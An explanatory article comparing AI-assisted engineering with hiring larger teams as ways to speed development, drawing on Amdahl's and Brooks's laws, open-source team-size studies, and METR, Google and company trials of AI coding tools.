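# AI-assisted research and engineering compared with larger teams: which speeds up development more?

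## What is being compared when AI help is set against a bigger team?

AI-assisted research and engineering means using AI systems for part of product development, such as writing code, running tests, reading the results and suggesting what to try next. In software, it now relies mostly on coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. A developer that wants to move faster can give these tools to its staff or hire more people. Both options cost money and increase the work done in a month, but in different ways.

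Coding agents are recent. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, its staff wrote their code themselves until 2023. From 2023 to 2025 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and after that agents began to write and edit whole files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to usage data Anthropic published in 2026.

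The choice between AI tools and more staff matters more at companies that build AI, because a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. Forecasters disagree about how strong this feedback loop is. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that its strength depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to more research effort. It also depends on how much of the work can usefully be done in parallel. This limit matters a great deal if AI help amounts to extra staff, but much less if it makes existing staff faster.

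The difference can change a forecast by years. In April 2026, Anthropic published a productivity figure of 4x for its Mythos Preview model without making clear what the figure measured. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered the possibility that it meant the model's help was worth as much as everyone at the company working four times faster. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and guessed that the help was worth a speedup of about 1.55 times. If the 4x reading were true, Greenblatt's median forecast for an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company would shift from four years away to about 1.3 years, mostly because it would show that AI was already further along than Greenblatt had thought.

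### A ten-day cycle

In each round of development, someone chooses a change, builds it, tests it and looks at the result. The iteration cycle is the time from choosing a change to knowing whether it worked. A developer can shorten that cycle or run more cycles in parallel.

A team might have a ten-day cycle, with four days of coding, four days of waiting for a test run on the company's computers, and two days of review. If an AI tool makes the coding four times as fast, coding takes one day and the whole cycle takes seven, so the cycle is 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast. Even if the tool wrote the code instantly, the cycle would still take six days, which is about 1.67 times as fast as the original.

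The general rule is Amdahl's law. If part of the work took a share *s* of the original time and a tool makes that part *β* times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*β*) times faster. Here *s* is 0.4 and *β* is 4.

Now suppose the developer hires a second team instead of using the AI tool. Each cycle still takes ten days, but two run at once. Over seventy days, the single team with the AI tool completes ten cycles, one after another, while the two teams without it complete fourteen, in seven rounds of two.

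Two teams that each run seven tests finish fourteen in the time one faster team finishes ten, so the bigger staff gets through fourteen unrelated ideas sooner. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, as when engineers trace a fault or tune a design step by step, the two teams can go only seven steps deep while the faster team goes ten.

The four days of waiting suggest that another input matters, which is experiment compute, the computing power a developer uses to test research ideas rather than to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who lack compute can't tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and that computers sit idle or run pointless tests without researchers' ideas to test.

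The example shows how soon a shortage of computers can limit progress. Suppose one test run fills all the computers the company has. Two ordinary teams need them for eight days in every ten, which just about works if the teams stagger their runs. A third team would raise the demand to twelve days in ten. If the two original teams got the AI tool instead, they would want eight days of runs every seven days, so their cycle could not fall below eight days. Neither more hiring nor faster coding would then help much until the company bought more computers or found a test that needed less computing time.

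Hiring can also shorten cycles, and AI can also increase their number. A second reviewer might cut the two days of review to one, and one person can run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. A fair comparison has to count how a given tool or hire changes both the length and the number of cycles.

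### Serial and parallel uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, distinguishes serial from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of X means that AI is as useful as having all the researchers do everything X times faster. A parallel uplift of X means that AI is as useful as having X times as many researchers.

The Redwood Research post frames similar definitions as choices for a company. The serial uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them all up to have everyone on its staff work X times faster, in meetings and in thinking as much as in coding. The parallel uplift is the X at which it would be indifferent between keeping the tools and growing X times larger without them, with newcomers who have the same spread of skills as the present staff and know the company equally well. This condition favors the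 larger company, since real recruits need time to learn the job. Even so, Greenblatt considers a parallel uplift much less useful than a serial uplift of the same size.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, illustrates the serial kind of speedup by comparing a researcher with a tenfold uplift to someone in a time warp, who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. A team of ten speeds up work less, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

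Serial and parallel uplift therefore measure the same help in different units, and the parallel figure should normally be larger. To match a staff that works twice as fast, a company would have to more than double its headcount. How much more depends on the parallelisation exponent λ, where n times as many workers give n^λ times as much effective labour.

So "a 5x gain" has no fixed meaning until the speaker says which unit applies. In the ten-day cycle it could be any of these:

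| What "5x" refers to | Effect on the ten-day cycle |
|---|---|
| Coding alone is five times faster | 6.8 days, or 1.47 times faster |
| Serial uplift of 5: the staff do everything five times faster | 5.2 days, or 1.92 times faster |
| Parallel uplift of 5: the help is worth five times the staff | Worth five ten-day cycles side by side, if there is compute for them all |

In the serial case, the cycle still takes more than five days because even when people work faster, they still wait four days for the computers.

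Other uses of "5x" are even less precise. Someone may mean that last week's work would have taken five times as long without AI, though without AI they might not have done that work. Others may base the figure on the share of code that AI writes. If AI writes 80% of the lines, people type only a fifth of them, but they still have to decide what to build and check the results. Greenblatt finds it hard to convert such shares into uplift.

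People who use the tools do not seem to distinguish between extra time and extra people either. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI and, separately, how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the question about copies, because splitting work between people loses some efficiency, but the answers were not clearly higher. Perhaps the loss is small for the work these people do. It seems at least as likely that most respondents had one rough number in mind and gave it both times.

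### Four levels of speed

A speed figure also depends on the level of work it measures. A tool can speed up a single task, a worker's whole output, a team's delivery of finished changes, or the progress of the product itself. The ten-day cycle gives a figure for each level.

| Level | What it measures | Gain from coding that is four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Time to finish one given piece of work | 4 times |
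| Worker | Value of everything a person produces in a given time | 2 times |
| Team | Time to carry a change through to a result | 1.43 times |
| Product | Rate at which the product itself improves | About 1.29 times |

How much the tool speeds up a worker, rather than a single task, depends on the share of the job it affects. In the example, staff put six days of work into each cycle, four on coding and two on review. With the tool, they put in three. That is a serial uplift of 2, provided they spend the saved days on equally useful work.

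Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, asks whether speeding up a share *s* of someone's work time by a factor of *β* raises output by *s* × (*β* − 1), and whether it matters if one measures that share before or after the AI arrives. The timing matters a lot. Coding took two thirds of the staff's time before the tool, and multiplying that share by *β* − 1, which is 3 here, would suggest a gain of 200%, when the staff actually gained 100%. Coding takes only a third of their time after the tool arrives, and putting that share into Amdahl's law would give a gain of just 33%.

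Workers also change what they do once AI makes some of their tasks faster. A note by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer keeps the same schedule and now completes eight pull requests a day instead of four, along with the same four documents. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these, at 41% if value is the square root of documents times pull requests.

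The gap widens as the tool improves. If the time per pull request falls from five hours to one, the same method gives gains of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. Studies therefore tend to overstate the gain if they time people on the work they now choose to do with AI, and to understate it if they keep people on their old tasks. This ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time sensibly, which METR acknowledges is often untrue.

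The most extreme cases are what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them so much easier. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. This saves an enormous amount of time compared with building it by hand, but the dashboard hardly improves the project.

Figures from practice show the same pattern, although they are uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code cut the time seven of its technical staff spent on tasks they did with it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats those factors as a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower. In the survey of 349 workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question. These answers are self-reported, and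 in an earlier METR study developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. The gap between reported speed and value is probably more trustworthy than either number, and METR had expected it to be wider.

AI speeds up a team less than it speeds up an individual worker, because finished code still has to wait for a run and then for a reviewer, and faster coding can lengthen both queues. Anthropic reports that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa infers a serial uplift of about 2.5 from that count. OpenAI likewise expects its overall pace to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

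Finally, the product may improve for reasons that have little to do with how fast the team works. An AI model gets better through better methods and through scale, as the company uses more computing power to train it. Greenblatt roughly attributes two thirds of the improvement to methods and one third to scale. If methods in the example improve 1.43 times as fast and scale grows as before, the product improves about 1.29 times as fast. Even this smaller speedup may not last, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a faster team uses them up sooner.

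Someone who starts from progress has to work backward to estimate how much AI sped up the researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress in the product and, by Cotra's account, found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before. Cotra estimates that if AI caused the doubling, it must now be speeding up the researchers by roughly ten times, but calls that figure very uncertain.

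## How much faster does a project go when people are added?

Adding people to a software project usually speeds it up by much less than their number would suggest, and sometimes slows it down. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1975) described the worst case in what he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification, but the reasoning behind it also applies to projects that are on time.

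Brooks criticized measuring work in person-months because people and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide a job and do it without communicating, as in picking cotton. In software, someone has to train each newcomer in the technology, the goals and the plan. Some tasks cannot be divided, and debugging is largely sequential. People who work on connected parts also have to keep each other informed. If every pair must coordinate separately, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. That is 10 pairs for a team of 5, 45 for a team of 10 and 1,225 for a team of 50, which is more than 120 times as many as for the team of 5.

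Brooks gave the example of a 12-person-month job that three people should finish in four months. The first month's work takes them two months. If the rest of the estimate holds, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months of work for the last month, and five people can do only five.

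On these figures alone, the larger team would finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five. But the manager also has to redivide the job among five people instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. If this adds three person-months of work, the gain disappears. Brooks judged that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

Amdahl's law, which limited the gain from faster coding in the ten-day cycle, also limits the gain from adding workers, even if they need no training or meetings. If only 80% of a job can be shared, ten workers finish it about 3.6 times as fast as one worker (1/(0.2 + 0.8/10)), and no number of workers can finish it more than five times as fast.

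*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which applies when extra workers take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same one sooner. In this example, ten workers could do 8.2 times as much work in the original time if they can share all the additional work. Hiring therefore looks much better to a developer who wants more output than to one who wants a given product sooner.

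### How many people equal a gain in speed?

A simple formula puts speed and headcount on one scale:

effective labour = s × n^λ

Here s is how many times faster each person works than before, n is how many times larger the staff is, and λ is the parallelisation exponent. Doubling the staff doubles output if λ is 1 and adds nothing if λ is 0. To match a speed gain of s by hiring alone, a developer needs n = s^(1/λ) times the staff.

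| λ | Effective labour from twice the staff | Staff needed to match double speed | Staff needed to match tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |

The value of λ matters more as the speed gain grows. To match a tenfold gain, a team of ten would need to grow to about 270 people at λ = 0.7, but to more than 3,000 at λ = 0.4. The formula is crude at such sizes, because it gives the same proportional speedup for growing from 2 people to 4 as from 1,000 to 2,000. It also leaves out the months in which newcomers are still learning.

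Greenblatt has said that 0.4 is about the lowest value he has heard of, and he believes it came from studies of software engineering. Some published results imply values well below 0.4, and others imply values above 1.

### What open-source records show

Open-source projects keep a public record of who changed the code and when, so researchers can compare a project's output at different team sizes. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) did this for 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They split each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (saved changes to the code) with the number of active developers in each. On average, commits rose as the 4/3 power of the number of developers, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

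They suggest two reasons for these rising returns. One contribution can prompt another, as when a developer spots and fixes a fault in new code. A few people may also do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the second reason is the main one, hiring more people of average ability would not make anyone more productive.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found the opposite in a study of 58 large projects, with more than 30,000 developers and 580,000 commits. According to Maillart and Sornette's reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), the number of commits per team member was inversely proportional to team size raised to the power of 0.75. For the amount of text changed per member, the power was 0.86. On those figures, doubling the team would raise its total output by only 10% to 19%.

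Maillart and Sornette argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of project. In their data, rising returns faded beyond 30 to 50 active developers, while Scholtes's group had chosen projects with more than 50. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) by applying both methods to both sets of projects. They found rising returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects when they used Sornette's method, and falling returns in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set when they used Scholtes's method. The choice of projects could therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

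Gut and Goldman traced more of the disagreement to how each group handled its data. Sornette's group appears to have left out periods in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant, which tends to remove the weakest slopes. When Gut and Goldman put those periods back, the number of projects with falling returns rose from 4 to 30 out of 206. Scholtes's group counted from a project's first commit. At that point a few founders may upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of projects with rising returns from 29 to 76.

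Together, the two corrections removed only about half of the disagreement. The two groups also measured team size differently, and Gut and Goldman did not test how much that mattered. Sornette's group counted only people active in a given five-day period, so a rush before a release can raise both the headcount and the output per head without either causing the other. Scholtes's group counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days, so a volunteer who sent in one small fix in March still counted as a team member in October.

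This may explain much of the remaining gap. When Scholtes's group counted commits per developer active that week rather than per team member, the decline was much less steep, with an exponent of 0.24 instead of 0.75. Neither count closely resembles a company's payroll, where people work most weeks whether or not there is a rush.

In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems. They sampled 201 active GitHub projects from ten bands of team size, ranging from 2 to 1,711 people. They dropped unusually large commits, which often come from imported code, and measured output in eight ways over 42-week periods. Each doubling of team size was associated with a fall of about 13% to 21% in output per person, so total output still rose by 58% to 74%.

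The fall grew to between 22% and 30% in a comparison of teams with similar habits of collaboration. The comparison held constant how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of the edits were to other people's code. For a hiring decision, the smaller fall found without these controls may be the better guide, because growth also changes how people collaborate. The first control may also partly measure output itself, since someone who edits more code will naturally edit the code of more colleagues.

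Larger teams may lose efficiency partly because their developers share code. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) links the decline in output per person as teams grow to denser networks of people editing each other's code. But Gote and colleagues found that the number of teammates whose code a developer edits levels off once a team has around 50 people. Most people in a large project evidently do not coordinate with everyone else, so Brooks's n(n − 1)/2 is better seen as an upper limit on the number of pairs who coordinate.

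Team size also explains only a small part of the differences in output per person, at most 11% in the simplest comparison by Gote and colleagues. Among small teams, output per person varied by a factor of about 10,000.

### What company projects show

Companies usually have paid staff and a product to deliver, so their records better reflect the choice a developer faces. In *History is the Key to Estimation Success*, Armel (2016) compared 1,060 IT projects from the database of QSM, which sells software estimation tools. About half had teams of four or fewer, and the rest had five or more. The typical large team was about four times the size of the typical small one.

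On projects of 5,000 new or changed lines of code, the larger teams finished 24% sooner, at three times the cost and with more than twice the defect density. On projects of 50,000 lines, they finished only 6% sooner, or about 12 days, at four times the cost and with three times the defect density.

QSM found even less benefit on information systems with 100,000 lines of code. A team of 32 would typically finish only about a week earlier than a team of four, but would use 178 person-months instead of 24.5. Large teams also made more than five times as many defects, and QSM thinks the time spent fixing them cancelled out much of the gain.

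These comparisons probably make hiring look worse than it is, because managers may put more people on projects that are urgent, complicated or already in trouble. Two programs of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. Even so, QSM found elsewhere that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. That is a poor return on the money, but not the delay one would expect from Brooks's law.

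Lawrence Putnam of QSM derived a similar tradeoff from earlier projects. In his equation, program size is proportional to effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3). For a program of fixed size, effort is therefore proportional to 1/time^4, and average headcount, which is effort divided by time, is proportional to 1/time^5. Finishing in half the time would take 16 times the effort and 32 times the staff, which corresponds to a λ of 0.2.

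Putnam found the exponents in a fairly uniform set of projects, with much of the code in assembly language, and acknowledged in QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* that the equation is not exact. Other models use different exponents, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Bertrand Meyer, in the same publication, reports that estimation models broadly agree that extra spending can cut a schedule by about a quarter at most. By Putnam's equation, a cut that large would take more than four times the staff.

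Converted to the same exponent, the results look like this:

| Source | What it compares | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Commits and the people active in the same five days | About 1.33 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Weekly output and everyone active in the past 295 days | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| Gote and colleagues | Output and the people active in the same 42 weeks | 0.66 to 0.80, or 0.48 to 0.64 with controls |
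| Armel | Time to finish with small and large teams | 0.20 for 5,000 lines, 0.04 for 50,000 |
| Putnam | Time to finish a program of fixed size | 0.20 |

For a developer with a long list of things to build, a λ between 0.5 and 0.8 seems most reasonable. Doubling speed by adding people would then take 2.4 to 4 times the staff. This range for λ is based on correlations in open-source projects, so it could be far off for a company. For a developer who needs one particular product sooner, the evidence suggests a λ of 0.2 or less, although the figures from company projects are probably too low because of how managers choose team sizes.

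Research teams can also lose effort by duplicating each other's work. If ten teams each pick at random from the same ten equally promising ideas, they will try only 6.5 different ideas on average, which gives a λ of about 0.81 before accounting for coordination. Economists who model research use an exponent of this kind to allow for duplicated effort. They often assume its value, because duplication is hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find in data on research spending and results. A single company should duplicate less work than a whole field, since its managers can give each team a different idea.

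### When hiring works

Hiring works best when newcomers have enough time to become useful. The software engineer Steve McConnell (1999) stopped believing Brooks's law, arguing that it implicitly covers only the last phase of a project and that managers may not know whether they have reached it. Research quoted in Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* found that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but does not always delay it, since the schedule may have room to absorb them.

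In Brooks's own example, adding people would shorten the project if more work remained. Suppose 36 person-months of work remain instead of nine. Three people would need another 12 months. If two more join, with the same month of training and the same three person-months lost to reorganizing, the work takes 8.4 months. The time lost is the same as before, but the newcomers now have more than seven months to do useful work.

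The case for hiring is also stronger when work can be split into independent parts. Brooks accepted that the number of people a project can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. Two teams testing unrelated ideas, as in the earlier seventy-day example, lose little by working side by side. A developer can sometimes create this independence, and Gote and colleagues suggest splitting a codebase into modules that different teams maintain.

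New people may also bring skills that the team lacks. Roberto (2024) counts added expertise as a real benefit, while summarizing research by Staats, Milkman and Fox that found people tend to overestimate the benefits of a bigger team and underestimate its drawbacks. The formula for effective labour leaves out this benefit because it counts all workers equally. If a product has been waiting a month for someone who understands its database, one suitable hire could save more time than several general programmers.

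Unlike most ways of adding people, round-the-clock coverage shortens the cycle. Three shifts could in principle do the ten-day cycle's six days of coding and review in two, cutting the whole cycle to six days. For the human part of the work, tripling the staff would then triple the speed, a λ of 1. In practice, each shift has to explain its unfinished work to the next, so this suits watching test runs and fixing failures overnight better than designing a new system.

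## Do AI tools make individual developers faster?

AI tools don't add people to a team, so they avoid the training and coordination that limit the gain from hiring. They still have to make their users faster, and trials have had conflicting results. Developers using AI finished a task in less than half the time in one trial but took 19% longer in another. The trials covered different tools, tasks and people, and the tools have changed so much since 2022 that results for one generation don't reliably predict results for the next.

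### METR's trial in early 2025

The evidence for the slowdown comes from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

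Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked before and after another developer reviewed their work. Because developers defined each task before the coin flip, they could not look more productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

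Over 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, developers needed 19% more time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and they were even further off, expecting cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

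The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their misjudgment was specifically about the effect of AI. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so developers never see the comparison. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

People may overlook other changes in their work too. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used AI assistants and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code, but also deleted much more and switched between activities more often. Respondents to a separate survey of 62 professionals said AI had made them more productive and noticed little other change. The logs and the survey covered different people, so this is only a hint that developers miss some of the extra work.

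Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such settings.
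- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting for it took 4%, so slow responses alone cannot explain the result.

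Inexperience with the tool may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so some may have built more than the task required. The trial had too few developers to show how much each cause mattered.

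The researchers did not expect the result to hold everywhere. They thought AI might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models could speed up even the developers they studied.

### The follow-up from August 2025

METR started a new trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the earlier trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories.

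The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR reports these results as speedups of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time, though it is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both intervals include no effect, and *METR's developer productivity research (2026)* criticizes posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

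METR (2026) considers its data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept that condition.

Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and ten ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%. All eleven would take 40 hours without AI and 21 with it, a saving of almost half. If the developer keeps the big task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. However, the eighteen hours saved on the big task may overstate its value,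 as with the dashboard described earlier.

The earlier trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to define for the study. The 19% slowdown may therefore apply only to small, well-defined tasks, even for these 16 people.

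Agents also made working time harder to measure. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and writes documentation for another project during the hour it runs. The task takes ten minutes of labour but seventy minutes from start to finish. The longer figure matters if the next change depends on the result. Participants told METR they found it hard to report their time on such tasks.

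Some developers also left unfinished some of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR thinks the measured savings are probably a lower bound. It also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

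*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)* reanalyzes the follow-up to look for tasks and people that gained more than average. It finds that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

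To allow for the missing data, the reanalysis assumes that half of the work is missing and that its time savings were near the high end of what METR observed. That raises the overall time saving to about 20%, which would make developers 1.25 times as fast, but this is a rough guess. Assuming that half is missing may be too generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks they held back. But the method could also miss the largest gains, because a task that AI finishes ten times as fast is far outside the range of the observed data.

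### Company trials with earlier tools

Trials of older and simpler tools found clearer gains. GitHub Copilot, launched in 2022, was at first an autocomplete that suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took about 56% less time. The programmers were freelancers from the website Upwork, and about half earned less than $10,000 a year, so they may have had little in common with the staff of a large software company.

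*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access to an AI autocomplete tool and tracked their normal work. According to a Korean summary of the paper, the Microsoft trial began in September 2022 and the Accenture trial in July 2023.

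Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks, measured as pull requests, by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* also lists increases of 14% in code updates and 38% in how often developers compiled their code (turned it into a program they can run). If these estimates are right, each pull request contained about a tenth fewer updates, so part of the 26% may come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The extra compiling could mean that developers tested more ideas, or that they needed more attempts to get the code working.

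*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that Google ran in the summer of 2024. The company had 96 of its engineers add the same logging service to existing code, which meant editing ten files. Half could use Google's AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings and wrote code from plain-language requests. Engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the rest. After adjusting for differences such as seniority, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

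### Why the results differ

Converting the results to the same unit makes them easier to compare. In the table, 1 means that AI made no difference.

| Tools | Who did what | Speed or output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, early Copilot | Freelancers wrote a simple web server | 2.3 times as fast |
| Autocomplete, from 2022 | Staff at three companies did their normal work | 1.26 times the output (1.06 to 1.46) |
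| Google's AI features, 2024 | Google engineers did one set task | 1.27 times as fast (0.97 to 1.67) |
| Cursor and Claude 3.5/3.7, early 2025 | Open-source developers worked on projects they knew well | 0.84 times as fast (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Coding agents and other tools, from August 2025 | Ten of the same developers | 1.22 times as fast (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Coding agents and other tools, from August 2025 | 47 new developers on more varied projects | 1.04 times as fast (0.92 to 1.18) |

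Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the freelancers and METR's developers. The freelancers wrote a simple web server, a common exercise that probably appears many times in AI models' training data. They also had automatic tests to check their work, and Google's engineers were finished once their tests passed. METR's developers had to satisfy human reviewers with high standards for style, documentation and testing. In early work on some of the same projects, METR found that agents running Claude 3.7 could often write the core of a solution but left out important documentation and tests. Such code would pass a test of whether it runs, but a developer on the project would still have plenty to do.

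The effect of experience seems to depend on the kind of experience. In the three company trials, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more than junior ones, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Familiarity with the code may matter more than seniority. Google's engineers had never seen the files they had to edit, so AI could save them some reading, while METR's developers already knew the code they were working on.

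Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though individual studies typically used only five. Timing a fixed task leaves out work that people take on only because AI made it easier. Counting pull requests includes that work, but counts a trivial change the same as a difficult one. A developer could therefore spend just as long on each task with AI and still look more productive in a company trial that counts pull requests.

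### Evidence on newer coding agents

Few randomized trials cover the agents of 2026, partly because so many developers now refuse to work without them. Anthropic avoided this problem by recruiting social scientists who had not yet started using coding agents. It gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months from March 2026. After six months, those given access had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers (Anthropic, *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026).

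Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. Many participants also made little use of the offer. For example, 34% of those with free access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of being offered an agent, and regular users may have gained more.

The largest study of AI tools in software development, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who chose to adopt AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to about 180%.

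Those developers made 2.8 times as many commits but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install. Someone still had to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for release. The drop from 2.8 to 1.3 is a better guide to the value of agents than either figure for code alone, although a release can contain more improvements than it used to.

Even the smaller figure may be too high, because people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to guard against this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same test on coding tools without AI. Still, the 40% gain in commits they found from autocomplete is well above the 14% gain in code updates in the randomized company trials.

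Other comparisons give mixed results. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post by Schulz on Cursor's website, describes a University of Chicago study in which companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. Merging means accepting a change into the shared code. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after they began working with agents, with 228 others as a control group. The agent users' coding effort stayed about the same, but they tested more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer. More careful testing could save time later without increasing the amount of code.

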